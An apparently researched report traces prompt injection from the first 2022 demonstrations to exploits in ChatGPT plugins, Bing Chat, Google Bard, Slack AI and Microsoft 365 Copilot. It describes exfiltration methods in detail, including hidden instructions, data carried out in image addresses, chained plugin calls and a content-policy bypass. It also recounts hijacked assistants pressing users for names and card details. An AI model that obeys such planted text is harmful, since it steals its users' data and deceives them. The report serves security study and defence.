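# Prompt injection: from predicted attack to exploited vulnerability in AI products

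## Indirect prompt injection and the claim it is used to test

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The attacker writes instructions into something the system will later read, such as an email, a web page or a code issue, so that the system acts for the attacker. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with its user beyond the planted text. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and worked out what an attacker might do with it.

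Because researchers described indirect prompt injection so early, it is a good test of a broader claim about AI security, which this report calls the deployment claim: attackers carry out the attacks researchers foresee once deployment makes them worth the effort. The claim has a modest version and an ambitious one, and the same evidence can support the modest version while leaving the ambitious one open.

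### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one, appends it and repeats. An assistant is an application built around this loop. Before each answer, the application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and any outside material the task needs into one long text. The model therefore receives the developer's rules and a sentence from a stranger's web page in the same form, as tokens in one sequence.

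Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database engine can never interpret data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party can trick into using its powers on their behalf. He considers language models "inherently confusable", unlike ordinary confused deputies, which can be repaired.

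Developers label the parts of a current chat model's input with role tags, which show whether a passage comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool such as a web browser. Each role is meant to have a different level of authority, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions. But the tags are tokens too, and the model has to learn what they mean during training.

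Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well that works. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. The scores depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. In a related test on another kind of text, sentences that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag scored 88% as user text and 9% as tool text in one model.

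A model seems more likely to act on a passage when it represents the passage as user-like. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can take actions through tools) send out private data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers detected the least confusion to 70% where they detected the most.

Part of the problem is that a standard model gives each token one embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input, so a word enters as the same numbers whether it belongs to a command or to a quoted email. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated pairs of coordinates in the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that data and instructions differ from the first layer. To measure the effect, they placed a stray instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and gave a model a high score if it executed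 the stray instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. Scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over conventional versions of the same models, with no training against attacks. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another, so the method reduces these attacks but does not reliably block them. The tested models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and the method requires the application to know beforehand which text is data.

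### From a planted line to an unwanted action

In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant can read Nadia's email and manage her calendar. A stranger sends her a newsletter about houseplants. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added a sentence asking any AI system that processes the message to set a reminder for Friday to water the plants. Nadia does not open the newsletter.

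The next morning, Nadia asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. The application fetches the messages and extracts their text, which removes the difference between white letters and any others. It combines that text with the developer's instructions and Nadia's request, and passes everything to the model. As the model writes the summary, it may also produce a tool call, a line in a fixed format that makes the application run one of its functions, in this case adding a calendar entry. If it does, the application checks whether Nadia's account has permission to add entries, finds that it does, and adds the entry. Nothing in the tool call shows that the request came from the newsletter rather than from Nadia. She gets a decent summary, and on Friday she also gets a reminder she didn't ask for.

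The example is harmless only because of what the stranger wanted and what the assistant could do. If the assistant can also send messages or load web addresses, the same sequence can end in exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place the attacker controls. If the assistant summarises new mail on a schedule, the attack becomes zero-click, meaning it needs no click or other specific action by the victim. Even an assistant with no tools could give Nadia a slanted summary.

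The attack also often fails. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a plain injected command to upload a file of secrets. Most of the models, which date from 2025, complied in 0% to 2% of cases, but gpt-oss-20b complied in 26%. Low rates protect an individual user fairly well, but they offer less protection against an attacker who can send the same message to many inboxes or keep rewording it.

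### Direct injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. Nadia, for example, might type a message meant to override the developer's instructions and make the assistant print them. In the indirect form, the user is innocent and is often the victim. David C gives the example of an applicant who hides an instruction in his CV, which can influence how a recruiter's system scores it even though he has no access to that system.

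A jailbreak targets the model's own safety limits, as when a user tries to get a chatbot to give weapons advice that its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which an attack is prompt injection only if a developer's trusted text has been concatenated (joined) with untrusted text from elsewhere.

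Others distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection less sharply. Greshake and colleagues noticed that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but that the jailbreak worked when it arrived through a web page, so a single attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's text imitates a more trusted role. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put the two under one heading in its 2025 list, according to *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a page by Promptfoo, which sells AI testing tools. Keeping them apart is better for testing the deployment claim, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for his own use has stolen from nobody, and counting him would make theft by injection look more common than it is.

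### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Three acronyms from ordinary software security turn up throughout the history of the attack.

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. Each record has an identifier so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, and the authority for a commercial product is often its maker. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, an authority should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will become public, and the product falls within its scope. A vulnerability is a weakness that "can be exploited", even if nobody has exploited it yet. Authorities may not base the decision solely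 on the fact that a product uses AI. A way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. This rule fits prompt injection awkwardly, because a researcher who only gets past an injection filter may get no record for it.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the US nonprofit MITRE, is a catalogue of types of weakness that CVE records can cite as the cause of a flaw. Its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, dates from November 2024 and covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish that data from the developer's directives. In a note on the entry, MITRE cautions that an indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as a third-party source that the developer should not have trusted. A search for CWE-1427 will therefore probably miss some cases.

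The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Version 4.0, released on 1 November 2023, divides the measurements into four groups (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023). The base group describes qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time and between users, such as how easily an attacker could use it and what damage would follow. The base score "Measures Severity, not Risk", according to a heading in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), so a flaw can have a base score of 9 even if no criminal has ever exploited it.

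### Five stages between an idea and a victim

Reports about prompt injection often run together events of very different weight. Five stages keep them apart.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Researchers have shown a working attack, with no hostile use | A published account of the target, the method in outline and the result; a mock-up will do as the target |
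| Production vulnerability | Someone has shown a flaw in a product that real customers use, and the maker has acknowledged it | The maker's advisory, fix or public statement |
| CVE record | An authority has published an identifier for the flaw | The record itself |
| Hostile attempt | Someone who means to harm or deceive has planted an injection, whether or not it works | The planted text or a reliable description of it, with signs of intent |
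| Exploitation with victims | A hostile attempt has worked and affected real users or systems | An account from a victim, maker or investigator that ties a specific effect to the injection |

A product can get a CVE record without ever being attacked. Researchers find the flaw and report it privately, the maker repairs it, and an authority publishes the record. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got its record although Microsoft knew of no affected customers. The stages can also happen out of order. A criminal can plant instructions on a web page for any assistant that reads it, without targeting a particular product and before any record exists. "Exploit" is a looser term than any of the five. It covers any working attack on a particular product, including the many that researchers have built.

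The intent behind an injection is often the hardest thing to establish. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on web pages and in server responses. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate reputations. A count of injections therefore includes those planted by site owners to keep crawlers off their articles as well as those planted by scammers, because both use the same technique.

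Official lists of exploited flaws also need careful interpretation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that set it up, requires reliable evidence that a threat actor is actively using the exploit against organisations. SecurityWeek reported that CISA also counts failed attempts, such as those against a decoy, but excludes scanning, research and proof-of-concept exploits. An entry is therefore good evidence of a hostile attempt, but it does not prove that there was a victim.

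### The deployment claim in two forms

Greshake and colleagues already gave the reasoning behind the claim in their paper. Attacks on machine-learning systems had typically required powerful algorithms and optimisation techniques. An injection requires only a few sentences of ordinary language, and the researchers' own injections often worked on the first try, even with spelling mistakes. They argued that attacks this easy could give attackers "economic and practical incentives". David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which was public knowledge in the 1990s. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow as companies build generative AI into most applications. However, he relies on a brief account of one precedent, in which the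 delay was more than ten years.

The weak form of the claim is that working exploits appear once products offer something to steal. If it is true, exploits against real products should appear after the products gain features such as mailbox access or the ability to run commands. They should also cluster in the products with the most valuable access, and makers should acknowledge them. Exploits built by researchers count. Evidence against the claim would be a widely used assistant with access to private data that capable people had examined for years without finding a working exploit, or a pattern of exploits unrelated to what the products could access. The weak form is a modest prediction, because if models cannot reliably separate instructions from data and makers pay researchers to look for flaws, somebody will probably find one.

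The strong form of the claim is that criminals use these exploits at scale. A single theft would not establish this. If it is true, there should be repeated campaigns by unrelated groups, with identifiable victims and losses, and they should grow as more people use the exposed products. The claim would look doubtful if hostile attempts had stayed rare, crude or mostly unsuccessful even though assistants with valuable access had been widely used for years and exploits were publicly known. This might happen because criminals do better with stolen passwords and ordinary phishing. It might also happen because defences have made injection unprofitable, in which case the claim about incentives could still be right even though the prediction failed.

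Both forms of the claim need a time limit, because a defender who can wait indefinitely for the attacks can never be wrong. The time has to run from the date when a product with something worth stealing reached ordinary customers. Even then, a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence if nobody is in a position to notice them. Nadia would spot an odd reminder in her calendar, but she might never learn that her assistant had sent a copy of her mail to a stranger. The absence of known victims is the strongest evidence against the claim when makers or investigators have searched the relevant logs and published what they found.

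## The first demonstrations and their predictions, 2022–2023

On 3 May 2022, Jonathan Rodriguez Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, sent OpenAI the earliest known report of prompt injection. He had found that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was already selling to developers, would follow instructions inside a text he gave it to classify. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and made the exchange public on 22 September.

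A Twitter user called himbodhisattva had the same idea that month, asking on 13 May whether the equivalent of SQL injection would work on services built around GPT-3. The tweet used the phrase "prompt-injection attack", but the name did not catch on until September.

Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstration in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. They wrote 40 injections that told a model to put an item in the wrong category, then checked by hand whether the answer changed. By their count, the injections succeeded 42.5% of the time on BERT, an older model from Google, and 67.5% of the time on two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. These figures are weak evidence that the models obeyed the injections, because such models were built to fill in missing words, not to follow instructions. A changed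 answer may mean only that the attacker's word appeared nearby. The paper's GPT-3 example is closer to the attack as it later developed. In that example, the model favored the attacker's label over the correct one by a margin of nearly 14%.

Branch and colleagues submitted their paper on 5 September 2022. Six days later, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter that anyone with access to GPT-3 could try. He asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. The model printed the taunt, even after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison gave the attack its lasting name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and warned that it would work on the products developers were building on GPT-3. He also got the model to print the developer's instructions.

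Preamble bases its claim to have been first on its own emails, which it has published. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a December post for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) also wrote that Cefalu reported the flaw privately in May and Goodside made it public in September. If those dates are right, OpenAI was told of the flaw about four months before most of its customers heard of it.

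### Four days from public example to live target

On 15 September 2022, four days after Goodside's posts, a recruitment startup called Remoteli.io released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. Twitter users took it over almost at once, making it repeat nonsense and reveal its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work. One user demanded a threat against the US president, and the bot posted that "we" would overthrow him if he did not support remote work. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, records the hijacking as *Incident 352* under the same date.

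These were direct injections. The people tweeting at the bot were its users, and the company that ran it was the one harmed. But they were working attacks on a live application, carried out by strangers without permission. In a comment of 23 September on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (2022), Cefalu gave the attack's use "in the wild" as one of his reasons for publishing his report to OpenAI.

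The attack therefore remained purely hypothetical for less than five months after the private report and only four days after the public examples. This only partly fits the deployment claim. People attacked as soon as there was something to attack, but they did it for amusement, so the episode is little evidence of what criminals would do for money. The short interval also limits how much foresight the researchers can be credited with, since Cefalu and Goodside found the flaw by using a model that developers were already building on. The question still open was what harm the attack would do, and to whom.

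### Perez and Ribeiro measure the attack

The early examples showed that injection could work, but gave little idea of how often. The first substantial measurements came in November 2022 from *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), a paper for a safety workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Perez and Ribeiro tested GPT-3 with 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. They attacked each prompt using PromptInject, their program for assembling attacks from interchangeable parts. They tried both "goal hijacking", which aims to make the application print a sentence the attacker has chosen, and "prompt leaking", which aims to make it print the developer's instructions.

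Perez and Ribeiro report that hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and leaking 23.6% against text-davinci-002, the most capable of the five GPT-3 models they tested. Changing only the formatting moved the hijacking rate between 43.6% and 58.6%, and rewording the request moved the leaking rate from 2.9% to 23.6%. Hijacking succeeded 70% of the time when the target sentence was harmless and 49.3% when it was a call to kill. An attacker could discover these effects by trial and error, which supports their warning about "low-aptitude, but sufficiently ill-intentioned agents".

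They also concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. Hijacking worked 13.8% of the time on the smallest model, between 23.8% and 30.5% on the next three, and 58.6% on text-davinci-002. The trend rests largely on text-davinci-002, and the success rates for the middle three models do not rise consistently with size. It still seems plausible, since a model that follows instructions better will also follow an attacker's instructions better.

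Later evidence suggests that training can break the link. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) reports a similar hijacking test on four newer models. When the attack text went into the prompt unaltered, it succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 96% on the much newer GPT-4.1 mini, but 68% on GPT-4o mini and 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Later releases were not consistently less susceptible.

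### Indirect injection on mock applications

Perez and Ribeiro assumed an attacker who types into the application. Once products fetched text by themselves, an attacker could put instructions in that text instead. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot that could read search results. An accident soon showed how this indirect attack could work. When somebody asked the chatbot to look up a user who had written a critical post about it, the chatbot read the post and gave hostile replies.

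Greshake and colleagues investigated what an attacker could do deliberately. They posted their paper, *More than you've asked for*, later that month. In May they posted a much expanded version, *Not what you've signed up for*, which relied on different evidence.

The researchers had no access to Bing Chat for their first tests, so they built their own chat application from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and LangChain, an open-source library that companies were already using in products. Depending on the test, the application could search the web, read the page the user had open, load a web address, send email or consult an address book. Each tool returned material the researchers had prepared and touched no real system.

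One test put a short injection in a comment inside a copy of the Wikipedia article on Albert Einstein, where an ordinary reader would not see it. When the user asked about Einstein, the application read the article, followed the comment's instructions and ran a search that led it to a second, longer set of instructions. It then answered in a pirate accent, which showed that the attack had worked. The first injection made up only 1.8% of the text given to the model.

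The other tests added one capability at a time:

- With email and an address book, the application read a message containing instructions and forwarded it to all the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same.
- With a simple memory that survived between sessions, a hijacked application saved part of the injection in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked about their last conversation. It then read the notes and fell under the attacker's control again.
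- With web access, a hijacked application checked the attacker's server for new orders before answering the user.
- With search, it could coax the user into giving a real name and pass the name on inside a search query.

Some of these attacks did not work smoothly. The model often failed to ask for the name or send it back, and the researchers found it not very persuasive. They also had trouble getting it to keep fetching new instructions over several exchanges. They expected more capable models to do better at both.

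The February paper also included small tests on two real products. The researchers asked ChatGPT to read an article into which they had inserted an instruction, and ChatGPT answered all later questions in a pirate accent. They supplied the article themselves, so the test only simulated an assistant fetching a page. In GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, text in one open file could change the suggestions in another. The effect was much weaker in larger programs, and the researchers could not say how practical the attack was because GitHub kept secret how Copilot chose which surrounding code to use.

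### The live demonstrations on Bing Chat

The researchers gained access to Bing Chat after the first version of their paper was out, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Microsoft had built the chatbot into a sidebar of its Edge browser, where, with the user's permission, it could read the page open in the main window. Greshake published a demonstration in which the page contained an instruction in text of font size zero. Once the user began a conversation, even without mentioning the page, Bing Chat took on a new persona, again with a pirate accent, and tried to find out the user's real name. In another example, it said it was placing an order and asked for credit card details.

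Greshake told Vice that the injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. He added that an attacker did not need to own the website, since a comment posted on somebody else's could be enough. The demonstration was public by 1 March 2023, when Willison linked to it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, about three weeks after Microsoft announced the product.

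The expanded paper also demonstrated attacks that did not involve personal data. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. They also told it to avoid *The New York Times* as a source, and it searched, without being asked, for material to discredit the newspaper. In one session it cited an article about the newspaper losing its Twitter verification badge as proof that the newspaper had lost its credibility. Other injections made the chatbot time out, return links without text, or search for a corrupted version of the user's question and then sometimes invent an answer. An injection still worked when the researchers encoded it so that a person would not recognise it as an instruction.

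The researchers tested the live version of Bing Chat using files on their own computers, and planted nothing on the public web so as not to expose other people. They showed that Bing Chat would follow instructions in a page it read, but not that a planted page would come up in a stranger's search or that the stranger would hand over a card number. They thought an attack through a public page would work in principle, and pointed to people who had already put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages.

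### What they predicted, and how firmly

The paper's list of harms mixes attacks on a product with attacks on a mock-up, and the researchers attached different conditions to them.

| Predicted harm | Best demonstration | Firmness, and what the harm depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Bing Chat pressed the user for personal details; the mock application could send a name out in a search query | A present danger, given a user who could be persuaded to talk and a route out such as search |
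| Fraud | Bing Chat asked for card details for an invented order | A present danger, though a clumsy approach might make the user suspicious |
| Manipulated answers | Bing Chat denied a known fact and attacked a newspaper's reputation | A present danger, because users of search chatbots might not check the answers |
| Disruption | Bing Chat timed out or gave useless replies | Already achievable, though not every time |
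| Tampered code suggestions | GitHub Copilot changed a suggestion in a small test | Uncertain; depended on how Copilot chose the code it read |
| Spreading between systems | The mock application forwarded an injected email | Feasible once assistants handled mail automatically |
| Persistence | The mock application reinfected itself from its notes | Expected, because makers seemed likely to add long-term memory |
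| Remote control | The mock application fetched orders from a server | Possible with web access, but keeping control needed a better model |

In February, the researchers wrote that they could not verify whether existing products were vulnerable, and that widespread adoption "might" open a new line of attack. By May they were more confident, and described their attacks as "practical and realistic to achieve with current technologies". The evidence from Bing Chat supported that claim for the attacks in the first four rows of the table, but not for those in the last three, which had worked only on an application that the researchers had designed to have the necessary tools.

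The paper predicted kinds of harm but gave no dates, frequencies or numbers of victims. A later observer can therefore check whether each harm occurred, and whether the condition attached to it had been met by then, but not whether the harms came later or more rarely than predicted. The paper left measuring success rates on Bing Chat to later work, because a long conversation with a real user involves too many variables, but it argued that an attack that rarely succeeds can still do significant damage.

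### Contemporary doubts and the answers to them

Many people first encountered prompt injection as a joke. On 16 September 2022, Hackaday (2022), a site for hardware and software hobbyists, recognised it as a proof of concept for a security exploit and compared it to SQL injection, but found it "much funnier" so far. That was fair, since the best-known victim that week was a bot that praised remote work. Preamble later took a similar view in *5 Years of Defending AI*, saying that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers in 2022 because the models were limited and had no connection to outside systems.

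In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, published the same day as Hackaday's piece, Willison (2022) wrote that his amusement had turned to "genuine concern" as he thought about what people would build next. He knew how to stop SQL injection and many other attacks, but he had no idea how to stop this one reliably. He wanted to be confident that he could before he shipped any software of his own built on a language model.

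Others accepted that the flaw was serious but expected a fix. Willison himself had hoped to send the model its instructions and its data separately, as parameterised queries do for databases. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for the two, and that an injection in the data field still worked. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in a strict quotation format, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found a way around it. When several people proposed using a second AI model to look for attacks, Marco Buono wrote an injection that also told the second model to report nothing wrong. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his original post saying that his own idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing design of language models.

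In March 2023 OpenAI published ChatML, a format that labels each passage with its source. OpenAI wrote that the labels offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", as Vice reported. They were an early form of the role tags that Ye and colleagues later found unreliable.

Greshake and colleagues doubted that filtering would do much better. A simple filter that does not follow instructions is hard to hijack but may miss an encoded attack. A filter capable of decoding the attack may also follow its instructions. In February they left open whether training with human feedback, the method that had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT, would protect a model or expose it further by making it better at following instructions. By May they pointed out that GPT-4's makers had trained it to resist jailbreaks, but that Bing Chat had still followed injected instructions. They compared the fixes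 they had seen to a game of whack-a-mole.

Microsoft responded to the Bing Chat demonstration by saying that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge and that the company was taking action to protect customers. Greshake noted that Microsoft was blocking Bing Chat from reading pages on the GitHub domain that hosted his demonstration. This stopped people from repeating the demonstration there, but an attacker could use another domain. Greshake expected that Microsoft would have to make Bing less useful until research produced stronger guarantees.

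Two further objections concerned the harm itself. One was that users would notice an assistant behaving strangely. Greshake and colleagues agreed that a careful user could defend against many of the attacks, but thought it unrealistic to expect people to watch every step an assistant takes. The other objection applied only to disinformation. Some scholars argued that false stories are already easy to write and that the hard part is spreading them. Greshake and colleagues replied that a search chatbot spreads them, because millions of people already go to it with questions.

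In April 2023 Willison, in *Prompt injection*, still doubted that people were taking the risk seriously enough, and had not yet seen a robust defence. The hardest objection to answer was that a hijacked model could do little damage without access to anything valuable, which Preamble later conceded was true in 2022. Greshake and colleagues could not test this on the products that mattered most, because they had no access to ChatGPT's plugins, which linked the chatbot to outside services, or to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which would read its customers' email and documents.

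## How new assistant features gave attackers something to gain, 2023–2024

ChatGPT's plugins and Microsoft 365 Copilot both reached customers during 2023, giving assistants access to the mailboxes and documents that the early demonstrations had lacked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced plugins on 23 March, reported that the company's testers had found ways for plugins to perform "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent emails if released without safeguards.

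### What a thief needs from an assistant

A prompt injection can steal data only if the assistant reads material that outsiders can write, can reach private data, and has some way to send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

Suppose Nadia's assistant meets all three conditions. It reads her mail, can search her documents and can load web addresses. The stranger who sent the houseplant newsletter can now use the newsletter to have the assistant find her latest bank statement and send the contents to his website.

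If the assistant reads only files that Nadia wrote herself, the stranger has to get Nadia to deliver his instructions. Roman Samoilenko found a way to do this in spring 2023, and Willison described it that April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023). A web page added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, so that they would reach ChatGPT if the visitor pasted the text there.

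If the assistant reads strangers' messages but cannot reach Nadia's files, an injection lets a stranger steal only what she has typed into the conversation. To get anything else, the stranger would have to persuade her to type it, as in the Bing Chat attack that used the hijacked chatbot to request a name and card number.

If the assistant cannot send data out, it may still find the bank statement and display it, but only Nadia will see it. OpenAI relied on this when it launched a plugin that let ChatGPT run code on uploaded files. The company blocked the code from accessing the internet, accepting that this made the tool less useful.

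The three conditions cover only data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete Nadia's files or give her a false summary. Two of the conditions are also easier to meet than they sound. Any chatbot holds private data once its user types in something confidential, and Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image or showing a link for the user to click.

### The features that met the conditions

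Web browsing exposed ChatGPT to text from anyone with a website. OpenAI offered it alongside plugins, first to people on a waitlist in March 2023 and then to paying subscribers from 12 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI's own browser could request pages but not submit forms. This would stop an injection from filling in an order form but would protect less well against data theft, because a page request can send stolen text to a server as part of the web address.

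Plugins connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. Some of the first twelve searched for flights or groceries. The plugin from Zapier, a company that links online applications, could read a user's email, files and Slack messages with the user's own permissions.

Email access meets the first two conditions because a mailbox contains private material and anyone can send messages to it. Shared documents are similar, because many services let people share files with someone who didn't ask for them.

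Long-term memory let ChatGPT store facts about each user. It also let injected instructions persist after the user had closed the page they came from. A product that lets an assistant control a whole computer can meet all three conditions by itself, since the assistant can read the screen, open files and use a web browser.

The usual way to leak private data was through an image in the chat window. Chat applications display the model's output as a formatted page, and if the output includes an image, the user's browser fetches it from whatever address the model wrote. An injection could make the model write an address on the attacker's server with private text attached. The browser would then send the text to that server when it tried to load the image, without a click from the user. A link works the same way but needs a click, unless the application opens it first. Slack and Discord fetch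 links to show previews, which *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) described as another possible leak.

### ChatGPT plugins, 2023

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, found the image leak in ChatGPT a few days after Samoilenko did and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. He warned that plugins would let an attacker exploit the leak remotely. OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it had no plans to change this, according to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*.

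In mid-May, Rehberger added instructions to the transcript of one of his own YouTube videos. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* reported that when he had ChatGPT summarise the video, it told a joke and called itself a genie. On 15 May, three days after OpenAI began releasing plugins to all paying subscribers, Willison (2023) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* that this was the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin he had seen in the wild.

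The first theft of private data followed on 19 May, when Rehberger asked ChatGPT to read a web page through WebPilot, a browsing plugin. Instructions on the page made ChatGPT call the Zapier plugin, find the user's latest email and summarise it. ChatGPT then sent the summary to Rehberger's server by having WebPilot load an address that contained it. Willison wrote in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that this was the first working theft of private data through plugins he had seen.

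The attack worked because text fetched by one plugin could trigger another without the user's approval, so neither plugin had to malfunction. Zapier fixed its side by requiring the user to confirm the action while logged in, according to Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. Without the login requirement, an injection could have told ChatGPT to open the confirmation link itself. OpenAI later required plugins in its store to ask for confirmation, but it did not enforce the rule consistently, according to Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

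OpenAI acted on the image leak in ChatGPT in December 2023, about eight months after Rehberger reported it. Microsoft had closed the same hole in Bing Chat on 15 June, 68 days after his report, according to Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called OpenAI's fix "a bit weird" because the application checked whether each image address was safe instead of blocking all outside images.

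### Google Bard Extensions, 2023

In September 2023 Google gave Bard, its chatbot at the time, Extensions that let it read a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive files. Rehberger worked on an attack with Greshake and Joseph Thacker, another security researcher. Singh, writing for HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, describes their work as helping Google test Bard.

An attacker could plant instructions in a Google Doc and share it with the victim. When Bard read the document, it would copy part of the conversation into an image address. At first this failed because Bard had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load images for a page. But the list covered Google's own domains very broadly, and Google lets its users run small programs on one of them. The researchers wrote a program there that recorded whatever it received, so the browser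 could send the stolen text to an address the policy allowed.

The demonstration extracted only the opening words of a conversation, and getting the instructions right took ten attempts, according to Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September, and Google confirmed on 19 October that it had fixed it. Google had not changed the policy and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger guessed that a new filter was stopping Bard from putting data into image addresses. Willison (2023), in *Hacking Google Bard*, thought such attacks were inevitable wherever an assistant combined private data with untrusted text.

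### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages. It searched the user's private channels and all of the company's public channels, including those the user had never joined. PromptArmor, an AI security company, realised that an employee could therefore get instructions into colleagues' Slack AI searches by posting them in a public channel, without sending those colleagues anything.

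In a demonstration of an attack on Slack AI, a user kept a secret key for a software service in a private channel. The attacker opened a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages, and the answer included a link disguised as a prompt to log in again. The link contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the private channel as its source, which would have made the theft hard to trace.

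The attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, and the victim had to click a link. But on 14 August, Slack began including uploaded files in Slack AI's answers. PromptArmor argued that an outsider might now be able to carry out the attack through a document that an employee had downloaded and shared, though it had tested Slack AI before the change and had not tried this.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting everyone in a workspace search public channels was "intended behavior". The search did work as intended, but Slack's reply did not address PromptArmor's complaint that text from a public channel could control an answer containing private data. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack announced a patch the next day. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have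 allowed insider phishing* described the issue as a phishing problem.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot, August 2024

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. Rehberger's attack began with an email or shared document containing instructions. When the user asked Copilot about that item, Copilot followed the instructions and searched for other messages, such as one with sales figures or a login code. It did this without asking the user, which Rehberger had not expected.

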